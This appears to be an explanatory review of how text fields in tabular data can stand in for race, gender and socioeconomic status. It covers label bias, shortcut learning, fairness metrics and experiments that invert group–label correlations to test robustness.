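# Text fields as proxies for race, gender and socioeconomic status in tabular prediction

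## How a text field can stand in for race, gender or class

Tabular prediction uses a table of past cases to estimate an outcome for new ones. Each row describes one case, such as a patient, a loan or a job applicant. One column, the label, records the outcome a model should learn to predict, such as whether the patient died, the borrower repaid or the employer made an offer. Most of the other columns are structured features, which hold numbers (age, income) or categories (type of insurance). Many tables also have text fields, which hold free writing such as a nurse's note, a caseworker's record or an admissions essay.

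Race and gender are protected attributes, meaning that law or policy restricts unequal treatment based on them. Many laws do not protect socioeconomic status (a person's standing in income, education and occupation), but it poses the same technical problem. Developers often leave protected attributes out of the table, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes to keep the model from treating people differently by race, for example. Removing the column may not prevent this, because a model can infer much of the missing information from the wording of text fields. People from different groups tend to write about different things, and professionals write differently about people from different groups.

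Whether a text field used as a proxy causes harm depends on why its wording predicts the label. Some possible harms do not appear in the accuracy figures developers usually check.

### How text enters a table

Most learning algorithms for tables accept only numbers, so the developer has to convert the text. The oldest method gives each word in the vocabulary its own column and records how often the word occurs in each row's text. A refinement called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies this count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number of texts that contain the word. In a set of 10,000 notes, a word found in 9,000 of them gets a weight of about 0.1 per occurrence, and a word found in only 10 gets about 6.9. The name of a church, a neighbourhood or a women's sports team is usually rare, so TF-IDF gives large values to words that can reveal group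 membership.

To create an embedding, a language model converts a whole passage into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Passages with similar content get similar lists. The developer adds this list to the structured features, often after compressing it. No single number corresponds to a word, so nobody can find a "gender column" by inspection and delete it.

A third option is to skip the conversion, write the row out as text ("Age: 43. Occupation: cook. Note: ...") and have a language model predict the outcome from it. The model then processes the name, postcode and note together, and can use whatever it learned about names and places from its original training data.

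Developers have good reason to include text. In *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 real tables with text columns and 445 combinations of encoding and learning algorithm, adding the text columns improved the average performance of every learner. The median text entry had only 17 characters, and 23% of the text columns held names, while 8% held free writing. TF-IDF with a strong tabular model gave good accuracy with little computation, and embeddings from large language models were competitive on tables where most of the text was free writing. The encoding sometimes makes almost no difference. On a diabetes table in *TILE* (2026), three tabular models, each tested with four encodings, all had an AUC between 0.976 and 0.979. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

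### Why deleting the protected column does not delete the information

Dropping the protected column is called "fairness through unawareness". The chapter *Classification*, from the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains why it tends to fail when a table has many features. Each feature may correlate only slightly with the group, as visits to a particular website correlate slightly with being female, but many such features together can identify the group accurately. If each of 101 independent clues points to the right group 55% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. With 401 such clues, it is right about 98% of the time. Real words are not independent, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but a page of prose contains many clues. A model that would have used the deleted column can then find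 what the chapter calls a redundant encoding of it and make essentially the same predictions.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how well application text predicts gender. They embedded the résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts from 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, leaving out the gender column. A linear model predicted the applicants' self-reported gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. Names and pronouns, which are common in recommendation letters, account for part of this, but the AUC was still 0.813 after the researchers neutralised such markers.

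Ordinary details can reveal gender and ethnicity even in an anonymised résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models inferred gender poorly when résumés listed only languages (a score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect). The score rose to 0.77 when extracurricular activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Inferences about ethnicity depended almost entirely on the languages a person spoke. If the table still includes names, they can reveal a good deal by themselves. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) inferred the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for an older method that combines surname and place of residence.

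Deleting the protected column can still be useful. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained models with and without the column on two sets of US census data and on records of Swiss job seekers. Dropping it lowered accuracy by less than 1% in every case and reduced the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions by 15% to 80%. They also reconstructed an Austrian system that withholds job training from people at the highest risk of long-term unemployment. With the gender column, the model placed women in the excluded category at a rate 4.4 percentage points higher than men. Without it, the difference fell to 1.6 points and the AUC went from 0.700 to 0.697.

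These were tables of structured features, and the benefit of deletion presumably depends on how well the remaining columns predict the group, which varies a lot. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the other columns of several standard datasets. The AUC was 0.68 for race in one census table and 0.93 for gender in another. The AUC for the application materials in the admissions study was higher still, at 0.996, so the results from structured tables are weak evidence that deletion would help much there.

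### Proxies, spurious correlations and shortcuts

People often use "proxy", "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" interchangeably, but the terms describe different things. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which someone can infer a protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of this relation between feature and group by the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group. A spurious correlation is between a feature and the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes such features as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". A trained model has a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation to make its predictions.

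A proxy can be stable. A first name will indicate gender about as well next year as it does today, and it does no harm if gender is unrelated to the label. A spurious feature may also be unrelated to any group. If the hospital with the sickest patients uses software that adds a standard footer to every note, the footer predicts death in the training data but will stop doing so when the hospital changes its software. The relevant features here are both proxies and spurious, because a word marks a group and the group happens to correlate with the label.

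*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world. For example, more women than men work as nurses, so words about nursing correlate with being female in any representative sample. Others come from data collection, as when a lender's archive contains rejected applicants from only one region. The survey counts a correlation as spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the intended task. A person has to decide what that task is, because training only rewards matching the labels. If the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones, a model matches the labels better by using the irrelevant ones.

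*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of text feature. Some are irrelevant to the label. For example, changing the director's name in a positive film review leaves the review positive. Others affect the label, but their effect depends on context. The word "not" is needed to interpret "not good", but it doesn't determine the label by itself, because "not bad" is mild praise.

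They state the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the feature x and have the label y. It is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place:

PN = P(Y(X≠x) ≠ y ∣ X = x, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that lack the feature and have a different label. It is the chance that inserting the feature would produce the label y:

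PS = P(Y(X=x) = y ∣ X ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

Y(X=x) is the label the text would have if the feature had the value x and the rest of the text stayed the same. An irrelevant feature has low necessity and low sufficiency. A context-dependent feature like "not" also has low sufficiency, but its necessity is high.

Joshi and colleagues tested the two types on a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to the text, and their context-dependent feature was the share of words that the two sentences have in common. They balanced the training labels so that neither feature predicted the answer. For each feature, they then trained a model on one group of examples, such as high-overlap pairs, and tested it on the other group. Performance carried over between examples with and without exclamation marks, but models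 trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs. Balancing had removed the correlation between word overlap and the answer, but high-overlap and low-overlap pairs still required different skills.

Some text that reveals a person's group is also relevant to the prediction, and some is not. A spelling habit common in one community probably has no bearing on whether a loan gets repaid. "Pregnant" in an emergency note reveals the patient's sex, but it also changes what a given blood pressure means. "Shelter" in a caseworker's record is associated with poverty, but it also describes the person's housing, which the model may need to consider. A developer who treats every proxy as noise will discard such relevant information.

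### A worked example

A hypothetical table has two groups of equal size, A and B, and a yes-or-no label. In the training rows, 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a positive label, so group membership predicts the label correctly in 80% of rows. The developer has deleted the group column, which leaves a structured feature and a text field. The structured feature matches the label 70% of the time in both groups. In the text field, a certain word appears in 90% of the texts from group A and 10% of those from group B. The word's presence or absence therefore identifies the group correctly 90% of the time, and it carries no other information about the label.

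The word matches the label when both agree with the group (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or when neither does (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). In total, it matches the label 74% of the time, more often than the structured feature does.

If the two features' errors are independent, the word is right and the structured feature wrong in 0.74 × 0.3 = 22.2% of all rows, and the reverse is true in 0.26 × 0.7 = 18.2%. The most accurate model therefore follows the word whenever the two conflict. The structured feature then never changes a decision, although it is the only column that distinguishes between members of the same group.

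Now let the model go into use in a place where label and group agree in a share q of cases. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. The accuracy of the model becomes

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Accuracy falls to 70% at q = 75%, and the advantage over the structured feature is gone. At q = 50%, where the label is unrelated to the group, accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. If the link reversed and q fell to 20%, accuracy would be only 26%. A test on rows held back from the original table would not reveal these drops, because q is still 80% there.

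### Error rates and fairness measures

The same example illustrates the measures that researchers use to compare groups. Y is the label, Ŷ is the model's prediction and G is the group. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model predicts to be positive. The false negative rate is the share it predicts to be negative, or one minus the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model predicts to be positive. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for group A.

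| Measure | Formula | With the word, q = 80% | With the word, q = 50% | Without the word, q = 80% | Without the word, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(Ŷ = Y) | 74% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = g) | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% |
| False positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = g) | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Precision | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G = g) | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 90%, 37% | 70%, 70% |
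| Equal opportunity gap | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = B) | 80 points | 80 points | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity gap | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = B) | 80 points | 80 points | 24 points | 0 |
| AUC | P(a positive case scores above a negative one), ties counting half | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that the model finds. With the word, the gap is 80 points both before and after the shift, because it depends only on how often the word occurs in each group. Accuracy changes with the shift, and it can also hide the model's failure within each group. Before the shift, the model is right 74% of the time in both groups, so a developer who compares accuracy between them finds nothing wrong. Yet in group A the model gives a positive prediction to 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives.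 Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, reveals this failure because it is 50% within each group, compared with 70% for the structured feature.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the positive prediction, regardless of their true label. In the training data, the structured feature alone produces a gap of 24 points because more members of group A are positive, even though its error rates are equal across groups. The word produces a gap of 80 points, more than the 60-point difference in the labels. Höltgen and Oliver show that a model's predictions can exaggerate a disparity in its data like this even when its probabilities are accurate on average for each group, because a yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls.

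A score is calibrated by group if, among the people in each group who receive a score of r, a fraction r are positive: P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, G = g) = r. The structured feature is not calibrated by group in the training data, since its positive predictions are right 90% of the time in group A and 37% of the time in group B. Equal error rates do not produce equal precision when the groups have different proportions of positives, so a study that reports only one of the two may make a model look better than it is.

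Which errors do harm also depends on what "positive" means. If it means a job offer, a low true positive rate means that qualified people miss out on jobs, but if it means a predicted loan default or a predicted need to remove a child from home, false positives harm the people wrongly flagged. *Classification* describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion.

### Three routes to harm

The example left open why the label agreed with the group in 80% of the training rows, and the kind of harm depends on the reason. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal scheme for medical images that also applies to text. It separates the true condition Z from the recorded label Y, and features caused by the condition from features caused by group membership. It defines a dataset as unbiased if the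 group-related features add nothing to the prediction of Y once the condition-related features are available. A dataset can fail this test because the groups differ in how people record the condition, how common it is, or how it manifests.

**The label records biased decisions.** Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups, so P(Y ∣ Z, G) depends on G. It does not lower measured accuracy. Suppose that in the worked example half of each group truly deserves a positive label, and that prejudiced decision-makers produced the 80–20 pattern. The model's accuracy against the recorded labels is still 74%, but predictions based on the word match the truth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time.

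Isley and colleagues deliberately added gender bias to a set of application scores. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, raised the men's by an average of b points, lowered the women's by an average of b points, and trained models on the altered scores. They then had language models rewrite each application in a male-presenting and a female-presenting version. Each point of b widened the difference in predicted score between the two versions by about 1.8 points, where full reproduction of the added bias would have widened it by 2. At b = 2.5, almost no women were left in the top-ranked fifth. The models trained on embeddings predicted the original scores less accurately than a model restricted to 396 criteria drawn up with admissions staff. They predicted the altered scores more accurately, so a developer who had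 only those scores would have chosen them over the better model.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain when adding a feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests that includes neighbourhood will therefore rate that person as the greater danger. For models linear in the extra feature, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among cases alike in the other features, it correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Checking this condition requires some knowledge of the true outcome,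 which developers usually lack.

Label bias does more damage where proxies are strong. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled positive cases from the disadvantaged group as negative in the training data and left the test data alone. In the census table where the other columns predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93, relabelling a fifth of the women's positives raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.08 to 0.21, and relabelling all of them raised it to 0.55. In the table where the AUC for race was 0.68, relabelling every positive in the disadvantaged group moved the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the reason in a formula that averages over the groups g:

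p(y ∣ x) = Σ p(y ∣ x, g) p(g ∣ x)

If the input x reveals a person's group, p(g ∣ x) is close to 1 for that group, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including a corrupted rule for the group with corrupted labels. Text that predicts gender almost perfectly makes this possible. When x contains little information about the group, the model applies the same blend of rules to everyone, and the sound labels of one group dilute the errors in the other's.

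**Group and outcome are correlated in training but not later.** As in the worked example, the labels are correct, and the condition really was more common in one group when the data were collected, so P(Z ∣ G) differed. Using the group signal raises accuracy on held-out rows from the same source. If the link weakens after deployment, accuracy falls by an amount that depends on how far q moves. Jones and colleagues prove that removing group information cannot improve accuracy as long as the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, so a conventional test will always seem to favour keeping the signal. Using the signal is sometimes legitimate. Some diseases are more common in one sex for biological reasons that will not change between hospitals, so the link is stable and using it improves the predictions.

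**The same words mean different things in different groups.** Here P(X ∣ Z, G) differs between groups, where X is the condition-related wording. A model that learns one meaning for everybody makes more errors in the group where that meaning is wrong. Measured accuracy is lower for that group from the start, without any shift in the data, but the overall figure can hide this. If a phrase matches the outcome 80% of the time in a group that supplies four-fifths of the rows and 50% of the time in the remaining fifth, the overall rate is 74%, the same as before.

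Research on depression offers a possible example. People with depression tend to use the word "I" more, and psychologists have treated this as a marker. According to *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, later evidence from social media showed the association in White but not in Black individuals. Rai and colleagues, who reported such a result for Facebook posts, suggested that depression may not show in Black individuals' language. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objects that Facebook is public, so people who expect prejudice have more reason to hide an illness there and might express it in private. If De Freitas is right, a model trained on private conversations might serve both groups well, but one trained on public posts will miss depressed Black users however many posts it has.

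When the same phrase means different things in different groups, a group signal in the text can help, because it lets a flexible model treat the phrase differently for each group. The remaining gap between groups is also harder to interpret. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that when a condition presents differently across groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them. A lower true positive rate in one group may then reflect a flaw in the model, or the text may contain less evidence about the people in that group.

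## Experiments that change the correlation between training and deployment

A researcher can test for a shortcut without knowing which words a model uses. The researcher sets the correlation between group and label in the training data, trains the model, and measures its accuracy on test data with a different correlation. If accuracy falls and nothing else has changed, the model was relying on the group signal. Most such experiments use text alone or structured features alone, so they give only indirect evidence about tables that combine the two.

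### Tweets, film reviews and speeches

In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) trained classifiers on three kinds of text. One task was to predict from a person's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. Gender was the confounder, a variable that influences both the text and the label. They inferred each user's gender from the first name, then collected up to 3,200 of the user's tweets and recorded which words appeared in them. They kept 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of gender and city.

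They drew training and test sets from this pool, choosing what share of the men in each set lived in New York, from 10% to 90%. In every set, half the people were men and half the people lived in New York, so if 90% of the men lived in New York, 90% of the women lived in Los Angeles. They did not alter any labels. If Y is the city and Z the gender, P(Y) and P(Z) stayed the same and only P(Y ∣ Z) changed. A standard logistic regression reached about 85% accuracy when the share of men living in New York was the same in the training and test sets, and accuracy fell to about 60% as the difference between the two shares grew.

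In another task, the classifier predicted whether a film review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Accuracy fell less, probably because only about 18% of the films were horror.

The last task, predicting from speeches whether a Canadian member of parliament was Liberal or Conservative, required no resampling. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament, so every Liberal in the training data was in the governing party. The Conservatives governed in the 39th, so the correlation between being a Liberal and being in the governing party went from 1 to −1. Speeches from the 36th Parliament alone cannot show whether a phrase is typical of Liberals or of governments, so the researchers added members of the 39th to the training data a few at a time. Standard logistic regression was among the slowest methods to recover.

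### How the adjustment works

Landeiro and Culotta's remedy requires the group to be recorded in the training data but not for new cases. During training, they add two columns that mark the group. To make a prediction, they calculate the result once for each possible group and average the results:

p(y ∣ x) = Σ p(y ∣ x, z) p(z)

This is similar to the formula from Jones and Glocker in the previous section, except that the weights are p(z), each group's share of the training data, instead of p(g ∣ x), the probability of each group given the text. The weights are therefore the same for everyone, even when a text contains many clues that its writer is a woman.

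The added columns also change what the model learns about individual words. This kind of logistic regression penalises large coefficients, so it spreads an effect over many correlated features. Once a column records the group, its coefficient accounts for much of the effect that would otherwise be spread over words associated with the group. Marking the group with a 10 instead of a 1 strengthens the adjustment, because a smaller coefficient then has the same effect and incurs a smaller penalty.

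When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, the stronger adjustment shrank the coefficients of "bestie", "makeup" and "leggings" to near zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of theirs. The gender words had small coefficients even before the adjustment, so someone who inspected only the model's most important words could easily have missed them. Together, though, such words greatly reduced accuracy. Under the largest shifts, the stronger adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than standard logistic regression, and with no shift it was at most about 2 points less accurate than the other methods.

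Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, explain when adjusting for a confounder should help. Leaving a confounder out of a linear model distorts a feature's coefficient by the strength of the confounder's link to the label multiplied by the strength of its link to the feature. If either is zero, there is nothing to correct. In Yelp reviews, for example, gender was hard to infer from the text, and a classifier trained to do so had an F1 score of only 0.64 (F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and 1 is perfect). Adjusting for gender made predictions of whether a review was positive slightly worse.

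The method also depends on accurate group records. In one test on the Twitter data, it raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but much of the gain disappeared as the researchers replaced more of the gender labels with wrong ones. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) extends the method to data without group records by using a separate classifier to predict the group.

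The same approach works on embeddings. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used clinical notes from pain patients at the University of Washington and intensive care patients in the MIMIC database. The label was whether a note documented drug abuse, and the confounder was the note's source, which is not a protected attribute. In training, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive. They then tested 1,287 combinations of source mix and positive rates.

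When many more of the positives came from MIMIC at test time, the adjusted model on embeddings outperformed the standard one by 0.04 to 0.06 in the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. When more came from Washington, the standard model was better by 0.01 to 0.02. This is expected, because a shortcut becomes more useful when the correlation behind it gets stronger. The adjustment therefore protects against harmful shifts but performs slightly worse when the shift is harmless or helpful.

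### Variables that nobody recorded

Often the developer does not know which variable will shift. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, tried to fill this gap with common sense. They assume that an unmeasured variable c exists such that the label depends on the features x and on c in the same way everywhere:

p_train(y ∣ x, c) = p_test(y ∣ x, c)

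The simplest example is a simulation in which a model predicts pregnancy from a patient's own report and a noisy clinical measurement. Most patients in the training data are truthful adults, so the standard model relies on the report. The test patients are adolescents who lie 80% of the time, which reverses the correlation between report and pregnancy. Truthfulness is the unmeasured variable, and a model trained with access to it gives more weight to the clinical measurement.

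For real data, the researchers showed crowdworkers the features and label of each training case and asked what else might explain the outcome. They converted these explanations to embeddings and trained a model to do well on the subpopulation above a certain size where it performed worst. A subpopulation could differ from the rest in its features, its explanations or both. The model uses only the original features to make predictions, so new cases don't need explanations.

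They applied this to New York police stops from 2003 to 2014. The model predicted whether a stop led to an arrest, using features such as the officer's stated reasons for the stop. In training, 80% of the stops came from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn, and all the test stops came from Brooklyn. The standard model was 60.5% accurate and the new one was 62% accurate. Using the true location instead of the crowdworkers' explanations increased the gain to just under 4 points.

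It is unclear how much information about location the crowdworkers added. A classifier predicted the borough from the features with 61.3% accuracy. Adding the words of the explanations raised this to 64.8%, but adding the arrest outcome raised it to 65.9%. The crowdworkers had seen the outcome before they wrote, so some of the information in their words may have come from it. The content of the explanations did matter in some way, because randomly shuffled explanations produced no gain.

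### Inverting a column in a pretrained tabular model

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, ran an inversion test on TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Models of cause and effect generate those tables, so TabPFN might favour stable relationships over coincidences. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts labels for other rows without further training.

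The researchers added a synthetic column of numbers to four standard tables. The column contained no information about any group beyond what the label implied. For positive cases, its values were centred on 1 in the training data and −1 in the altered test data. For negative cases, they were centred on 0 in both. The first figure in each cell below is accuracy after the inversion, and the second is the share of predictions that the inversion left unchanged.

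| Table | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (heart disease, 303 rows) | 87%, 87% | 68%, 70% | 49%, 51% |
| Bank (5,000 rows) | 97%, 97% | 94%, 96% | 90%, 93% |
| Law (law students, about 21,000 rows) | 21%, 27% | 56%, 62% | 19%, 25% |
| Adult (US census, about 48,000 rows) | 75%, 82% | 77%, 85% | 74%, 82% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations, and the Heart and Bank results support this. On the original Heart table, without the added column, TabPFN was 96% accurate and logistic regression 84%, so the inversion seems to have lowered TabPFN's accuracy by about 9 points and logistic regression's by about 35.

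The Adult result is weaker evidence than it looks. About a quarter of the people in that table earn more than $50,000, according to the figures in Ceccon and colleagues, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate, the same as TabPFN after the inversion. The share of unchanged predictions is also uninformative here, because if a model had labelled a fifth of people as high earners and then labelled no one that way, 80% of its predictions would be unchanged.

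TabPFN's performance collapsed on the Law table, and Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme imbalance in the groups and labels led the models to rely on proxies. The design of the test offers a simpler explanation, because the inversion moves only the positive cases and so does more damage where positives are common. The usual label for this dataset is whether a student passed the bar exam, and most did.

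The fairness results also need to be read alongside accuracy. On Heart, TabPFN's average demographic parity gap for age and sex was 0.22 on the original table and 0.25 after the inversion. Its equalised odds gap, which reflects differences in both true and false positive rates, rose from about 0.06 to 0.10. Logistic regression's demographic parity gap shrank from about 0.22 to 0.07, but after the inversion the model was wrong half the time, and a model that stops identifying positives in any group will have small gaps between groups.

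### Corrupted training data and clean test data

The relabelling experiment by Ceccon and colleagues, described in the previous section, also changes a correlation, making the link between group and label stronger in the training data than in the test data. In the same study, which covered five tables and two sets of medical images, they varied two other defects of the training data. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group to create underrepresentation, and repeatedly removed the column most correlated with the protected attribute to vary the strength of proxies.

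Underrepresentation had little effect. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the equal opportunity gap by at most 0.03 in any of the eight combinations of dataset and attribute. Label bias had a much larger effect, especially where other features predicted the group well, which is consistent with the contrast between the two census tables in the previous section. When every positive in the disadvantaged group was relabelled, the gap was between 0.48 and 0.67 in the four cases where other features predicted the group with an AUC above 0.9, and between 0.09 and 0.28 in the other four.

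Datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so this comparison alone does not prove that proxies were responsible. The experiment that removed columns is better evidence. In both tables with plotted results, the same amount of relabelling widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker. The change was larger in the Adult table, which started with strong proxies for gender.

There is less evidence on proxies without added label bias. When the researchers removed the strongest proxy for marital status from the unaltered Adult table, both the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap fell considerably. Removing the strongest proxy for race from a census table on employment barely changed either gap. In the Adult table, 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people have high incomes, so inferring marital status is very useful for predicting income even when the labels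 are accurate. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data that contain real differences between groups.

When a fifth of the positives in the disadvantaged group had wrong labels, leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap in six of the eight cases. In most of those six, the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

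### Why an ordinary test set hides a shortcut

Developers usually split a table at random, train on one part and test on the other. As in the worked example, both parts then have the same correlation between group and label, so the shortcut works in both. This test can reveal that a model has memorised individual rows, but not whether the shortcut would fail in another place or period, because every row comes from the same place and period.

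Choosing between models on such a test can make matters worse, because a model that uses the shortcut scores higher on it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares standard training with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a predictor that works equally well across subsets of the training data where the correlation differs. The comparison covers three text datasets, each with three ways of creating a shortcut. On ordinary validation data, standard training did better in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the shortcut was inverted, it did worse in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

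If the test data include the protected attribute, the developer can calculate accuracy separately for each combination of label and group. In the worked example, these four accuracies are 90%, 10%, 10% and 90%, which exposes the shortcut even though overall accuracy is 74%. They also make it possible to estimate accuracy in a population with any other correlation:

accuracy = Σ P_new(Y = y, G = g) × P(Ŷ = y ∣ Y = y, G = g)

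The sum runs over the four combinations of label and group. The estimate assumes that people with the same label and group will write, or be written about, in the same way as before. It also requires enough rows in the rare combinations. With 1,000 test rows, two equal groups and the 80–20 pattern of the worked example, each rare combination has only 100 rows.

Landeiro and Culotta use a similar idea to decide how strong their adjustment should be. They draw many pairs of subsamples from the training data, each with a different correlation, then fit a model on one subsample in each pair and evaluate it on the other. They choose the strength that best balances a high average F1 with a low standard deviation. A developer could run this check before deployment without new data, as long as someone has recorded the group.

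A developer without group records can test on data from a later period or another site, or rewrite texts so that they suggest a different group, as Isley and colleagues did with applications. Label bias can still go unnoticed if the test labels share it.

### How natural shifts compare

In the most extreme Twitter tests, the correlation between city and gender went from 0.8 to −0.8 or the reverse, a change of 1.6. To see how much such correlations change naturally, Landeiro and Culotta collected tweets by 520 members of the US Congress. They trained models to predict party using tweets from four-week periods in late 2013 and tested them on periods up to August 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. Its correlation with party changed by between −0.1 and 0.4, far less than in the artificial tests.

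Even so, the F1 of standard logistic regression fell from 0.785 when the correlation did not change to 0.64 when it changed by 0.4. The adjusted model performed about the same as the standard one with no change, but scored about 8 points higher with a change of 0.4. The adjustment therefore recovered about half of the loss, and other changes in political vocabulary may explain some of the rest. In the worked example, a change of 0.4 would mean that label and group agreed in 60% of cases instead of 80%, and accuracy would fall from 74% to 58%.

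Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 natural shifts in tables of structured features. For each, they trained models on some parts of the population, such as certain regions or types of insurance, and tested them on others. The losses in accuracy for a well-tuned standard model ranged from 1.25 to 34.5 percentage points:

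| Prediction | What differs between training and test | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 points |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 points |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | 5.1 points |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 points |
| Unemployment | Education | 1.3 points |
| High income | Region | 1.25 points |

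These figures do not measure how often shifts cause harm, because the researchers included only tasks with a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The shifts also differ from an inversion. In the diabetes task, the test data come from racial groups that are absent from the training data, whereas in the Twitter experiment the same groups appear in both and only their link to the label changes. Natural shifts can also change how common the label is, which artificial inversions often hold constant. In TableShift, the size of that change correlated with the loss of accuracy at about 0.7.

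Natural shifts and artificial inversions also lead to different conclusions about model choice. Across TableShift's tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after the shift. Part of this correlation must arise because some tasks are harder than others under any conditions, but it still suggests that natural shifts seldom reverse the ranking of models as completely as the inversions in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* do. Methods designed to improve robustness narrowed some of the gaps between accuracy before and after the shift in TableShift, but mainly by lowering accuracy before it. Artificial inversions are therefore a good way to detect whether a model uses a shortcut, but they poorly predict how much accuracy it will lose under a natural shift.

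### Real text and real protected attributes

Few recent experiments test a controlled shift using real writing and real protected attributes, and those that come closest use text without a table's structured features. It is therefore unclear whether good structured features would make a model rely less on group signals in the text, or whether the model would favor the text over those features, as it did in the worked example.

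Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, provide software that resamples a dataset to create shifts of any chosen strength. It measures the link between a yes-or-no label Y and an attribute Z by

log α = log [P(Y = 1 ∣ Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 ∣ Z = 0)]

A value of 0 means the label is equally common in both groups, and the difference between the training and test values is the size of the shift. One dataset has 25,880 samples of clinical text, with death as the label and the patient's sex as the attribute. Another has about 448,000 online comments, with hate speech as the label and race as the attribute. Race here refers to the people a comment mentions, so this dataset provides little evidence about how a writer's own race shows in the wording.

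Tan and colleagues found that standard training was vulnerable to these shifts. The toolkit includes 18 alternatives, some of them elaborate, but removing the correlation between attribute and label from the training data remained a strong option. Resampling can do this when each combination of group and label has enough rows. When one combination is rare, resampling can sacrifice a lot of data and accuracy. In Landeiro and Culotta's experiment on film reviews, balancing the data meant discarding most of the reviews, and accuracy was about 10 points below that of the other methods.

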